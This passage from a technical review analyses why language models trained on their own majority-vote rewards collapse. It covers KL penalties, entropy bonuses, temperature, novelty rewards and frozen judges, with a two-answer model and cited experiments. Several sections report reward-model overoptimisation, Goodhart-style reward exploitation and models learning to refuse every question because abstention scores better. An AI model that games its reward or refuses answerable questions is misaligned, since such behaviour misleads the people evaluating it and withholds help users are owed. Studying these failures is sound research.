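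Some training methods reset the reference only occasionally. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on rewards from automatic checks and periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, because the penalty would otherwise come to dominate the objective and stall learning. Resets let useful learning continue when the reward is reliable, but if the reward is the model's own majority vote, they also remove the limit on sharpening.

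A frozen reference limits sharpening only if β is large enough. A β of 0.001 sets no practical limit because the log-odds can rise by 1,000, which would leave the other answers with a combined probability of around 10⁻⁴³⁴.

### The penalty in the two-answer model

In label-free training, the pseudo-label can change as the policy changes. The following calculation, which does not come from a published paper, adds a frozen reference to the two-answer model.

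Let p again be the probability of the correct answer and z its log-odds. With three samples, a correct response matches the majority unless both other responses are wrong, so its expected reward is 1 − (1 − p)². A wrong response has an expected reward of 1 − p². The difference is 2p − 1, which equals tanh(z/2). The gradient of the KL divergence is p(1 − p)(z − z_0), where z_0 is the log-odds under the reference. Together these give

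$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac z2\right)-\beta(z-z_0)\right].$$

Without the penalty, this is the earlier function F(z). With it, the fixed points satisfy

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac z2\right)=\beta(z-z_0).$$

The left side is an S-shaped curve whose slope never exceeds 1/2, and the right side is a straight line with slope β. If β is at least 1/2, they cross once, at a stable fixed point. If β is below 1/2, they can cross three times, giving two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them.

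If the initial majority answer is wrong, it remains the majority answer at every value of β. When training starts at the reference, the penalty has no effect at first, and the reward moves the model further towards the wrong answer. The model can't cross p = 1/2 later, because the reward has no effect there and the penalty moves the model back towards the reference, which also prefers the wrong answer. The correct answer therefore always ends up less likely than it was at the start.

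The next table gives the end states for questions whose correct answer starts with probability 0.40 or 0.60. The last column applies these end states to the earlier example of 100 independent questions, where 80 start at 0.60 and 20 at 0.40, for an initial accuracy of 56%.

| β | Correct answer starts at 0.40 | Correct answer starts at 0.60 | Final accuracy on the 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
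| 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 72% |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.99997 | 80% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 80% |

A large penalty limits the damage on questions where the majority answer is wrong, but it limits the gain on the others just as much. The majority answer is right on most questions in this example, so the penalty lowers final accuracy. It can help only if it also prevents damage that spreads between questions.

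The penalty can also eliminate the collapsed state. Suppose the reference gives the correct answer with probability 0.6, but the policy now gives the wrong one almost every time. If β is above about 0.335, the only fixed point is on the correct side, so the model recovers. Below that, there is a second stable fixed point on the wrong side, and the model stays there. This difference would show up only if training were restarted from the collapsed model.

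Resetting the reference undoes this protection. With β = 1, training lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.40 to 0.32, where it settles. Resetting the reference to that policy and training again lowers it to 0.20, and two further resets lower it to 0.10 and then 0.04. With repeated resets, the penalty only delays collapse instead of changing where training ends. Resetting after collapse is worse, because the penalty then pulls the model towards the collapsed policy.

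These thresholds depend on details of the algorithm. Subtracting the average reward of all three samples, as in the earlier calculation, multiplies the reward part of the update by 2/3 and leaves the penalty unchanged, so a weight of β has the effect of 1.5β in the equation above. Larger groups, by contrast, need a larger β, because an answer with a slight lead wins the vote more reliably. The β that guarantees a single fixed point rises from 0.5 with three samples to about 1.1 with nine and 2.2 with 31.

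### When questions share a direction

The more important question is whether the penalty stops a shared preference from growing large enough to cause collapse, as it can in Ding's model.

The penalty can be added to this model by replacing F(z) with the right side of the equation for dz/dt. The penalty has no effect at the starting point, but it lowers the peak of the function, and the growth of the shared preference depends on the ratio of the peak to the starting value. A lower peak means less growth. The critical number of questions becomes

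$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln[G^*/F(a)]},$$

where G* is the new peak. This extension is also unpublished, and it keeps the constant 2.6 that Ding estimated without a penalty, so the results are rough. With the same values as before, λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, they are:

| β | Approximate critical number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 |
| 0.001 | 507 |
| 0.005 | 513 |
| 0.01 | 520 |
| 0.1 | 710 |
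| 0.2 | 1,210 |
| 0.3 | 3,400 |

The penalty hardly changes the threshold at the weights common in language-model training, but a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 shrinks the basin of collapse substantially. Above about 0.32, giving the same answer to every question is no longer a stable state in this model, because the penalty pulls too strongly toward the reference answer on questions where that answer is different.

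The value of 0.32 depends on the initial confidence and the number of samples, so it is a guide to the order of magnitude, not a recommended setting. It doesn't depend on λ, which is useful because nobody knows λ for a large language model.

### The price of always giving one answer

The KL divergence caused by collapse can also be calculated for any number of possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives some answer to a question with probability q, and the trained model always gives that answer. The KL divergence for that question is then at least ln(1/q). It equals ln(1/q) if the responses that end in that answer keep their relative probabilities, and is higher otherwise.

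If q is one in a million, ln(1/q) is about 13.8. With β = 0.001, the penalty for collapse is therefore at least 0.014, or 1.4% of the reward for a perfect vote. If collapse raises the average majority-vote reward from 0.5 to 1, the gain is about 36 times this minimum penalty. β would need to be about 0.036 for the minimum penalty to cancel the gain.

Incoherent text increases the KL penalty, but not necessarily by much. At the same weight, a collapsed response with a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ incurs a penalty of 0.1, which is still less than the gain of 0.5.

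Even a small penalty changes which policy is best. A model that always gives its original majority answer to each question now scores higher than one that gives the same answer to every question. If the majority answer started with probability 0.6, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51, so at β = 0.001 the majority-answer model scores 0.9995, compared with at most 0.986 for the collapsed model.

Collapse can still happen because training takes small steps that raise the objective from wherever the model currently is, rather than comparing complete policies and choosing the best. A difference of 0.014 between two distant policies has little influence on those steps.

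Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) make a similar calculation for a different kind of collapse in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They study models that score 1 for a correct answer, lose points for a wrong one and receive 0 for declining to answer. If answering everything loses points on average, refusing everything scores higher, and the KL penalty for total refusal is finite. If a model initially answers each question 88% of the time, refusing every time gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12) ≈ 2.1 nats, a penalty of 0.021 points at β = 0.01. They calculate that, across realistic settings, the KL weight needed to make refusal worse than the starting policy is higher than the 0.001 to 0.05 typical of training on human feedback.

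### Why the pull fades near certainty

As the model moves further from the reference, the divergence keeps increasing, but the penalty's pull weakens as the model becomes certain because the gradient includes the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero.

In the earlier case, the reference gives the correct answer with probability 0.6 and β = 0.5, so a collapsed model should recover. If the policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.001, the log-odds of that answer initially rise at a rate of 0.0027 per unit of training time. If the probability is 0.00001, the rate is 0.00005. The policy with the lower probability is further from the reference, but it initially recovers more than 50 times more slowly.

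According to Che and colleagues, a KL penalty fails to stop their models from refusing everything because the gradients of the reward and the penalty contain the same factor and so vanish together. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps, and the researchers measured both gradients as zero on those questions. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again.

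The shared factor multiplies both terms, so it cancels when they balance and does not change where the fixed points are. Che and colleagues prove that if every question had its own independent parameter, the penalty would still produce a finite balance point, and with a weak enough penalty the model would correctly decide whether to answer. In their analysis, collapse also requires parameters shared between questions, which matches the role of the shared direction in Ding's model. Fading affects how long the model takes to reach its end state or to return from a collapsed one. With β = 0.01, Che and colleagues estimate that the probability of answering would settle near 10⁻¹³ in one example, after a time that grows exponentially with 1/β.

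Another weakness of the penalty is that it covers only the responses the model currently produces. Che and colleagues show that once a model always refuses, changes to the answers it would otherwise have given no longer add to the divergence. Similarly, a model that always gives 0 or 1 without a derivation could get worse at writing correct derivations with almost no increase in the penalty.

The opposite KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), avoids the fading. It averages over responses from the reference, so it goes to infinity as the policy stops giving an answer that the reference gives. In the two-answer model, its gradient is p − p_0, where p_0 is the reference probability. When p is close to zero, this still pulls p up with a strength proportional to p_0.

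Some programs compute this opposite gradient without saying so. To estimate the usual divergence from a sampled response o, many use

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)}{\pi(o)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)}{\pi(o)}-1,$$

which appears, for example, in Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*. Its average over responses from the policy is the usual KL divergence. However, if the program differentiates the expression directly for responses it has already sampled, the average gradient is that of the opposite divergence. To check this, note that the derivative is (1 − π_ref/π)∇ln π. Averaged over the policy, the first part vanishes and the second becomes an average of −∇ln π over the reference.

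The choice makes a large difference to the end state. These are the values for a correct answer that starts at 0.40, again in the two-answer model:

| β | Usual KL gradient | Opposite KL gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.0004 |

The majority answer remains wrong in every case, but with the opposite gradient, the correct answer keeps about β times its original probability when β is small. That makes later recovery easier, for instance by adding correct labels.

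In a real run, even this pull depends on sampling. Most groups of responses from a nearly collapsed model don't contain the correct answer, and for those groups the estimated pull is tiny. When the correct answer does appear, at a probability of 0.001, the ratio π_ref/π is 400 and the pull is very large. But training programs often limit the size of each update, which would remove much of the benefit of these rare samples.

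### The same β can mean different things

Published values of β are hard to compare because programs scale the reward and the penalty differently.

Implementations of the KL penalty differ in how they treat response length. Suppose a program gives a reward once per response but subtracts the average KL divergence per token. A response of 1,000 tokens then receives a thousandth of the full penalty, so β = 0.001 has the same effect as β = 0.000001 with the full penalty. If the program averages both terms over the tokens, as GRPO does, the length cancels for responses of equal length and β has its stated effect. Plots may also show a per-token average. Shafayat and colleagues plot divergence this way, so you need to multiply by the response length to estimate the divergence of the whole response.

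GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, a seven-to-one vote has a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division triples the reward part of the update. A KL weight of 0.005 then has the same relative effect as a weight of about 0.0017 without the division. With an even split, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the equivalent weight is 0.0025.

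The division matters more as the group grows. Che and colleagues calculate that when one response in a group of G has a different reward from the rest, it receives an advantage of size √(G − 1), regardless of the reward's original size. That is 2.6 for eight responses and 5.6 for 32. In their setting, the division can therefore cancel the intended penalty for wrong answers. With majority voting, the division strengthens the push towards certainty as the model nears it, so the model ends up even further from the reference.

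### Experiments with self-assigned rewards

The most direct comparison comes from He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with and without a KL penalty of weight 0.005. With majority voting, the penalty produced small early gains and delayed collapse by about 40 steps, but it also made training more variable. Using 16 responses per question instead of 32 delayed collapse by a similar amount, from within 180 steps to within 220.

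They had expected the penalty to slow convergence. The two-answer model predicts that, with a frozen reference, the penalty also shifts the end state, but at β = 0.005 the shift is far too small to notice. The model also predicts that the critical number of questions will rise by about 1%, so you would expect a short delay followed by collapse.

He and colleagues argue more generally that methods designed for fixed rewards cannot stabilise training when the reward changes with the policy, and that the two forces cause oscillation instead of balancing. The increased variability fits this explanation, but the reward in the two-answer model also changes with the policy, and a strong enough penalty does stabilise it. Results from one small weight can't show whether the penalty fails in principle or was just too weak.

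They repeated the comparison with four confidence-based rewards, again with small penalty weights, and found little effect on training or test accuracy. The penalty made pseudo-labels slightly more accurate for the two entropy-based rewards, but those runs still collapsed. Only the runs that combined self-certainty with a penalty avoided collapse. Self-certainty was also unusually stable when they changed the number of responses or the size of the update batches, and it improved the model less than other rewards did, so the penalty may have done little to prevent collapse. One pass through DAPO took only about 270 steps in these experiments, so a delay of a few hundred steps would also have looked like prevention.

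The earlier collapses on DAPO and on science questions happened despite a KL penalty weight of 0.001. In the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues, the penalty grew as accuracy fell, but it was too small to reverse the decline.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 for logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. They trained Qwen3 models and Phi4-mini-instruct on 4,500 puzzles for three passes, or about 210 steps. They added the penalty because training on these puzzles was unstable without it. They report that majority-vote training still improved at first and then deteriorated, as it did in their mathematics runs, which had no penalty.

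The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned little with majority voting. Its average accuracy on the test puzzles was 0.8% before training, 3.6% after training with majority voting and 20.9% after training with correct answers. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 was not enough to prevent the decline. The experiment doesn't show whether the penalty delayed it, because there was no majority-vote run on the puzzles without a penalty.

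A very small KL weight can prevent collapse when the reward comes from correct answers. Liao and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to answer questions about the layout of rooms in videos. Training collapsed without a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.0001 prevented this, a hundredth of the weight that failed on the logic puzzles.

The two results are compatible because the penalty counters a different cause of drift in each. When the model drifts because of chance or numerical instability rather than the reward, even a tiny penalty can bring it back over time. In self-reward collapse, the reward itself pushes the model toward the bad state, and the penalty has to balance that push. Success with correct answers is therefore weak evidence that the same penalty weight is safe with self-assigned rewards.

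### What a stronger penalty would cost

These self-reward experiments use KL weights of up to 0.01, but the two-answer model suggests that removing the collapsed state takes a weight of about 0.3 or more. Experiments need to test that higher range with a frozen reference, including restarts from a collapsed model, though the penalty also starts to limit useful learning there.

The limit follows from the objective. Since the reward lies between 0 and 1, moving away from the reference can increase it by at most 1. The policy scores higher on the objective than the reference only if this gain exceeds the penalty, so the KL divergence can't exceed 1/β. This limit is 1,000 nats for the whole response when β = 0.001, and about 3.1 nats when β = 0.32.

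A budget of 3.1 nats is enough to make an answer certain if the reference model gives it a probability of about 4% or more. That may be acceptable for making a model more consistent, but it severely restricts teaching new methods of reasoning, which can require many unlikely word choices in one solution.

The restriction applies even if every label is correct. Suppose the reference solves a problem 1% of the time. With β = 0.32, training can raise this to at most 19%, because the log-odds can rise by only 3.1. With β = 0.01, the limit is too high to matter in practice. A strong penalty may therefore prevent collapse mainly by keeping the model from changing much.

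One response would be to start with a strong penalty and reduce it once the model's confidence on each question has passed 0.79, the level at which a shared preference stops growing in Ding's model. This is less certain to work in a real network, because high confidence did not always protect Ding's Transformers.

### Earlier results from reward models

Researchers encountered a related problem when they trained language models on the scores of a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models, the score from that model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose and then fell.

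At a given divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the policy's score from the smaller model but did not measurably improve its score from the large model. The penalty therefore acted much like early stopping in these experiments, determining how far the policy moved but not its quality at that distance. The researchers cautioned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Those reward models stayed fixed during training, so they are an imperfect comparison for self-assigned rewards. A majority-vote reward changes with the policy, so its errors can grow as the model drifts. Stopping at a given divergence may still preserve the early gains, but a weak penalty lets the model drift past that point.

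Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found that a KL penalty can fail even in theory. Suppose the reward equals a response's true value plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. A policy can then earn an arbitrarily high reward by slightly increasing the probability of responses with huge errors, while its divergence from the reference stays close to zero and its true performance does not improve. If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, optimisation can still produce a good policy.

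Majority voting avoids this problem because its reward never exceeds 1, so small moves away from the reference can't earn enormous rewards. Staying close to the reference also limits the loss of accuracy, which by Pinsker's inequality can change by at most √(KL/2). This guarantee is weak in practice, since limiting the loss to ten percentage points requires a divergence below 0.02 nats. Collapse under majority voting happens because the KL penalty for moving far from the reference is small.

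Later work proposed penalizing unlikely responses more heavily. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommended the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm and subtracts 1. If the reference gives an answer with probability q, a policy that always gives that answer has a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1. For an answer with a probability of one in a million, the chi-squared divergence is about a million, while the KL divergence is 13.8. With β = 0.001, switching from KL to chi-squared raises the penalty from 0.014 to about 1,000, far more than the reward can offset.

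For majority voting, this would heavily penalise giving the same answer to every question, on each question where the original model almost never gave that answer. It would not stop the model from settling on a wrong answer that was already common, and it would make rare correct answers hard to learn. At the same weight, the penalty for always giving an answer would be only 0.1 if the original model gave it 1% of the time, but about 1 if the original model gave it 0.1% of the time, which is as much as the model could gain.

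## Entropy bonuses and rewards for varied answers

Unlike a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near an earlier model, an entropy bonus rewards variety directly, with a weight c. It is meant to keep the model sampling several answers so that it can move away from a wrong one. Its effect depends on whether it applies to the words, the answers to one question, or the answers across many questions.

### Three kinds of entropy

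Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It equals −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and for two outcomes it is highest at an even split, where it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Three entropies matter in label-free training:

- Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in a response.
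- Answer entropy is the entropy of the final answers to one question, whatever text comes before them.
- Pooled entropy is the entropy of the final answers to all the questions in a batch, taken together.

Each has a different value in different kinds of failure.

| State of the model | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right on each question | Varies | Near zero | High |
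| Confident and wrong on each question | Varies | Near zero | High |
| Same answer to every question, repetitive text | Low | Near zero | Near zero |
| Same answer to every question, varied nonsense | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| Random guessing | Varies | High | High |

The first two rows are identical, so no entropy measure can distinguish a model that is right from one that is confidently wrong. Pooled entropy can be used to detect a model that gives the same answer to every question, even without access to the correct answers.

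Token entropy can fail to detect that collapse. The model that collapsed on DAPO wrote incoherent text and then gave the same final answer each time. If the incoherent text varies from sample to sample, token entropy is high even though the answer never changes, and a bonus on token entropy would reward the nonsense.

A model that writes sensible text can also earn nearly all of a token-level entropy bonus by varying its wording. The token entropies in a response add up to the entropy of the whole response, which is the entropy of the answer plus the entropy of the text once the answer is known. If a 200-token response averages 0.2 nats per token, the total is 40 nats, of which the answer to a yes-or-no question can contribute at most 0.69.

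### A bonus on the answers to one question

A bonus on answer entropy avoids that problem. The following unpublished calculation adds one to the two-answer model. The gradient of the entropy with respect to the log-odds z is −p(1 − p)z, so with three samples

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac z2\right)-cz\right].$$

The fixed points satisfy tanh(z/2) = cz. This is the equation for a KL penalty toward a reference that gives each answer half the time. If c is at least 1/2, the only solution is z = 0, a coin flip, which is stable. If c is smaller, the coin flip is unstable and there are two confident end states, one for each answer.

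The next table applies this to the earlier example of 100 independent questions, where the initial majority answer is right on 80 and the initial accuracy is 56%.

| c | Final probability of the initial majority answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 77% |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 71% |
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 50% |

A strong entropy bonus removes false confidence, but it leaves the model unsure of its answers and less accurate than before training. A strong KL penalty does less harm because it pulls the model's answer to each question back toward its original preference, which was usually right. Larger groups raise the threshold for the bonus, as they do for the KL penalty.

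With more than two answers, the outcome can also depend on where training starts. Suppose there are ten possible answers and three samples, with ties broken at random. For any two answers with probabilities q_a and q_b, voting and the bonus balance when

$$(q_a-q_b)\left[\frac43-\frac{q_a+q_b}{3}\right]=c\,\ln\frac{q_a}{q_b}.$$

Random guessing is stable if c is above about 0.13, but a confident end state also exists until c reaches about 0.24. At c = 0.2, a model that starts out giving its favourite answer less than about 30% of the time, with the rest spread evenly, ends up guessing randomly. If it starts above 30%, it ends up giving that answer 92% of the time.

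This matches *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, where a model choosing among ten letters avoided collapse when its initial answers were varied but stayed collapsed when it started that way. In the calculation, however, the model that avoids collapse ends up choosing all ten answers equally often.

The bonus also protects only weakly against a preference that spreads between questions. It treats yes and no alike, so answering yes to everything remains as stable as giving each question its own answer until c reaches 1/2. Adding the bonus to Ding's formula, with λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, raises the critical number of questions from about 506 to about 720 at c = 0.3. The same rough method gave about 3,400 for a KL penalty of the same weight.

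### When the reward is low entropy

Some label-free methods reward low entropy itself. If the reward is −H and the program adds a bonus of cH on the same entropy, the objective becomes

$$-H+cH=-(1-c)H.$$

Below c = 1, the model moves towards the same end state more slowly. At c = 1, the two terms cancel and training stops. Above c = 1, the model moves towards random output. No value of c gives a stable state between certainty and randomness.

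The cancellation is exact only if the program computes both gradients the same way. Dividing the reward's advantages by their standard deviation changes the balance during training. The Adam optimiser can remove even the delay, because its rescaling largely cancels the constant factor 1 − c.

### Balancing answers across questions

Ding proposes a bonus on pooled entropy. It targets the shared preference for one answer and, while answers are balanced, leaves the sharpening of individual questions alone. Let p̄ be the average probability of yes across the questions in a batch. The bonus adds

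$$c\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\ln\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}$$

to the update for question i. When p̄ is 1/2 the logarithm is zero, so each question sharpens as before. When p̄ rises above 1/2, the bonus pushes every question back towards no.

In the earlier example, half the questions start at a probability of 0.6 for yes and half at 0.4. Chance then raises every logit by 0.1, which brings the average probability of yes to 0.524. Voting produces an average update of +0.0105, which makes the shift grow. With c = 0.5, the bonus contributes an average of −0.0115, just enough to reverse the growth. With c = 0.25, it contributes half as much, and the shift still grows, but more slowly.

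For questions with initial confidence a, Ding calculates that the bonus stops the growth if

$$c>\frac{F'(a)}{4[p(1-p)]^2},$$

where F′ is the slope of F and p is the probability that corresponds to a. The threshold is highest for completely undecided questions, where it is exactly 1/2. It is 0.49 at a = 0.2 and 0.44 at a = 0.5. Any weight above 1/2 therefore works at every level of confidence.

Ding's simulations confirmed this with 16 random seeds per setting. At c = 0.5 and above, no run collapsed with up to 8,192 questions. For a = 0.5, accuracy stayed at 78%, the level that sharpening alone gives in these simulations, and the model became as confident as in healthy runs without a bonus. At c = 0.25, runs with 512 questions did not collapse but runs with 8,192 did, so the weaker bonus raised the critical size but did not remove it.

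The bonus allows an uneven split between yes and no answers. In the solvable model, once every question has a near-certain answer, a share f of yes answers can persist if c|ln(f/(1 − f))| is less than 1 (another unpublished calculation). Up to 88% of the answers can be the same at c = 0.5, and up to 98% at c = 0.25. A completely collapsed model would have to change some of its answers, but the bonus doesn't determine which ones, so restarting from collapse might restore variety without restoring accuracy.

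A stronger bonus can also do harm when one answer is correct much more often than the other, as Ding acknowledges. At c = 1, the largest stable share of yes answers is 73%, so if yes is correct for 90% of the questions, the model must answer at least 17% of them incorrectly.

### Balanced answers at chance accuracy

Ding then tested the bonus in one of his small Transformers, which began label-free training at 82% accuracy. At a sampling temperature of 2, in seven of eight runs, majority voting without a bonus made the network give mostly one answer. With c = 0.25, this happened in two of eight runs. With c = 0.5, 1 or 2, it happened in none of 24 runs, as the theory predicts.

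Yet accuracy fell to about 50% at every weight. The runs with c = 0.5 or more ended with nearly equal numbers of yes and no answers and an average logit size of about 7, which corresponds to 99.9% confidence. The network had learned to divide the inputs into two groups by a rule unrelated to the task. Ding compared the rule with simple features of the input, and none matched it on more than 58% of inputs.

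The bonus suppressed only the strongest of several patterns in which the network's answers move together, and another pattern then grew in its place. Before label-free training, Ding measured how strongly an update could move the answers in different patterns. The strongest, which moves every answer towards yes, had a strength of about 14,500. Three others, which move some answers towards yes and some towards no, had strengths of 5,100, 2,500 and 2,300, compared with 94 for a single question.

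Majority voting lowers the entropy of the answers to each question, and the entropy bonus raises the entropy of answers pooled across questions. Together they increase the mutual information between question and answer, which is the pooled entropy minus the average entropy per question and measures how far the question determines the answer. Increasing it need not make the answers more accurate, because a model that confidently answers yes to an arbitrary half of the questions and no to the rest reaches the maximum of 0.69 nats, as a perfectly accurate model would on balanced questions.

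Ding suggests damping every collective pattern that does not agree with the model's current predictions, but has not tested this. It would also preserve those predictions when they are wrong, so at best it would restore ordinary sharpening.

### Sampling temperature

Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler way to get varied answers. The program divides the logits by the temperature T before sampling, so a higher T makes the probabilities more even.

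In the two-answer model, raising the temperature delays collapse but also makes it more likely. If sampling and gradient calculations use the same temperature, setting T = 1.2 makes sharpening 1.44 times slower, but training still drives the probability of one answer to 1. An answer with a probability of 0.6 now appears 58.4% of the time, so a three-sample vote picks it 62.4% of the time instead of 64.8%, and the pseudo-labels get slightly worse. Lower initial confidence also lets a shared preference grow further. With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the critical number of questions falls from about 506 to about 390.

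The experiments fit both parts of this prediction. Raising the temperature increased the number of collapses in Ding's Transformers. When He and colleagues tuned temperature and other settings for language models, nearly every setting eventually led to decline. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites a finding by Luo and colleagues that, in training on checked answers, a higher temperature delayed the loss of token entropy but did not prevent it.

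### Falling entropy with correct rewards

Token entropy also often falls when models are rewarded for matching ground-truth answers. Researchers call this entropy collapse. It differs from self-reward collapse because accuracy can keep rising, but the model may stop trying alternatives and stop improving.

A fixed entropy bonus seems unreliable even in this easier setting. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports, citing work by Cui and colleagues, that an entropy term with a constant weight is not enough to prevent the loss of variety.

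Recent methods therefore target the updates that reduce entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of the decline and adjusts their weight during training. *UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause to tokens in correct responses that the model already predicts with high probability. In three models, entropy fell during ordinary training but rose when the researchers left those tokens out. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses semantic entropy to organise the training questions and controls token entropy separately.

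These methods would have a different effect with a majority-vote reward, where a token gets a positive advantage when its response agrees with the majority, which may be wrong. Reducing that token's weight would slow sharpening towards both right and wrong answers, so success with correct rewards is weak evidence of where label-free training would end.

High entropy at the start does not protect a model either. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and a variant of the same size that had already been trained on worked solutions. The original model had higher token entropy, but by step 200 its majority-vote rewards almost never agreed with the true rewards. For the variant, agreement stayed above 80% throughout. In a comparison of two Llama models, the one with higher entropy also did worse, failing by step 40. He et al. conclude that sharpening lowers entropy, but that this drop does not determine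 whether sharpening helps. These results agree with Ding's theory, in which uncertain models are more vulnerable to a shared preference.

### Rewarding different lines of reasoning

Another approach keeps the majority vote and also rewards responses that reach an answer in an unusual way. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called EVOL-RL. For each question, the program samples 64 responses to find the majority answer and trains on 32 of them. A separate model converts the reasoning in each response into a vector, and the program compares these vectors to measure how similar the reasoning is.

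A response gets a novelty score u between 0 and 1. The score is higher if the response differs from others on the same side of the vote and has no near-duplicate anywhere in the group. The reward is then

$$r=\begin{cases}0.5+0.5u & \text{if the answer matches the majority,}\\-1+0.5u & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

A response without a valid numerical answer gets −1. The method also uses a token-entropy bonus (c = 0.003) and a KL penalty (β = 0.001). It loosens the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability, which helps rare successful responses.

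Every majority response scores at least 0.5 and every other response at most −0.5. In the two-answer model, training on a split vote therefore still favours the majority answer, however novel the minority response is. When the vote is unanimous, novelty scores can change the reasoning but do not directly favour another answer. The end states for answers are therefore the same with or without novelty scores, and any protection must be indirect, for example if varied reasoning on one question improves the answers to others.

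Zhou and colleagues prove that a small reward for variety makes the best policy use every correct line of reasoning instead of just one. The proof assumes that the reward identifies correct answers. If the reward goes to the majority answer and that answer is wrong, then by the same argument the best policy would use every available line of reasoning that leads to it.

The experiments nevertheless show large gains over majority voting alone. They measure the accuracy of a single response and the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. The difference between these two measures matters most after training on just the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Majority voting left Qwen3-4B-Base with a score of 16.7% on both, which means it solved five problems on every attempt and the rest on none. Before training, it could solve about ten of them within 16 attempts. With EVOL-RL,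 it scored 20.6% on a single attempt and 40.9% within 16. On the AIME 2025 problems, which neither method used for training, single-attempt accuracy was 17.1% with EVOL-RL and 4.6% with majority voting.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained the same model on 500 problems from MATH. They measured the share of questions with a wrong majority answer that had at least one correct response. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45% to 38% with majority voting and rose from 45% to 56% with EVOL-RL. Average response length hardly changed with majority voting but more than tripled with EVOL-RL, to 1,983 tokens.

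When the run ended at step 180, the share was 34% with majority voting and 51% with EVOL-RL. The two measurements taken before training differed by 3.5 percentage points, so the fall from 56% to 51% could be noise, but it could also be the start of a slow decline. Zhou and colleagues say that EVOL-RL does not guarantee that a wrong majority will eventually lose.

They also varied the weight of the novelty score, which is 0.5 in the formula above, while keeping the other parts of the method.

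| Novelty weight | Single-attempt accuracy on MATH | AIME 2024 problems solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.4% | 32.4% |
| 0 | 79.3% | 27.0% |
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| 1.0 | 77.4% | 35.7% |
| 1.5 | 59.6% | 24.0% |
| 2.0 | 36.4% | 16.4% |

Above a weight of 1.5, a novel minority response can earn more than an ordinary majority response. Accuracy on MATH then falls far below its starting level, so rewarding variety too heavily is as damaging here as a strong entropy bonus is in the two-answer model.

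The effect of the small token-entropy bonus is less clear. After training on the 500 MATH problems, removing it lowered single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 only from 16.1% to 14.7%. After training on AIME 2024, removing it lowered accuracy from 17.1% to 6.6%, but removing both the bonus and the looser update limit gave 9.2%. Either the two mechanisms interact in a complicated way or the results vary considerably between runs.

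None of these comparisons tests whether novelty rewards prevent self-reward collapse, because the majority-vote runs did not collapse either. On MATH, those runs kept most of their gains in single-attempt accuracy, though their answers became less varied. The 180-step run covered the 500 problems about three times, and a test with a 35-billion-parameter model lasted only 30 steps. The same additions also improved training on known correct answers, raising single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 by 8.5 percentage points, so much of the benefit may come from better exploration in general. A direct test would use the full DAPO set, where majority voting reliably fails, and run for several times as long as majority voting takes to fail.

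## Frozen, slow-moving and multiple judges

With penalties and bonuses, the current policy still supplies its own pseudo-labels. Other fixes take them from a different judge, such as an old copy of the policy, a slowly updated average of its recent versions, or a vote among several models. Whether this changes the final result of training depends on whether the judge can collapse along with the policy.

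### A frozen judge

The simplest version of a frozen judge samples the starting model several times on each question, records the majority answer and trains on those fixed labels. In the two-answer model, the logit then moves towards the label at the rate p(1 − p), whichever answer is more likely under the policy. If the label is wrong, the probability of the correct answer falls to zero, even if it had reached 0.9. The policy therefore ends up giving the judge's answers, including the wrong ones.

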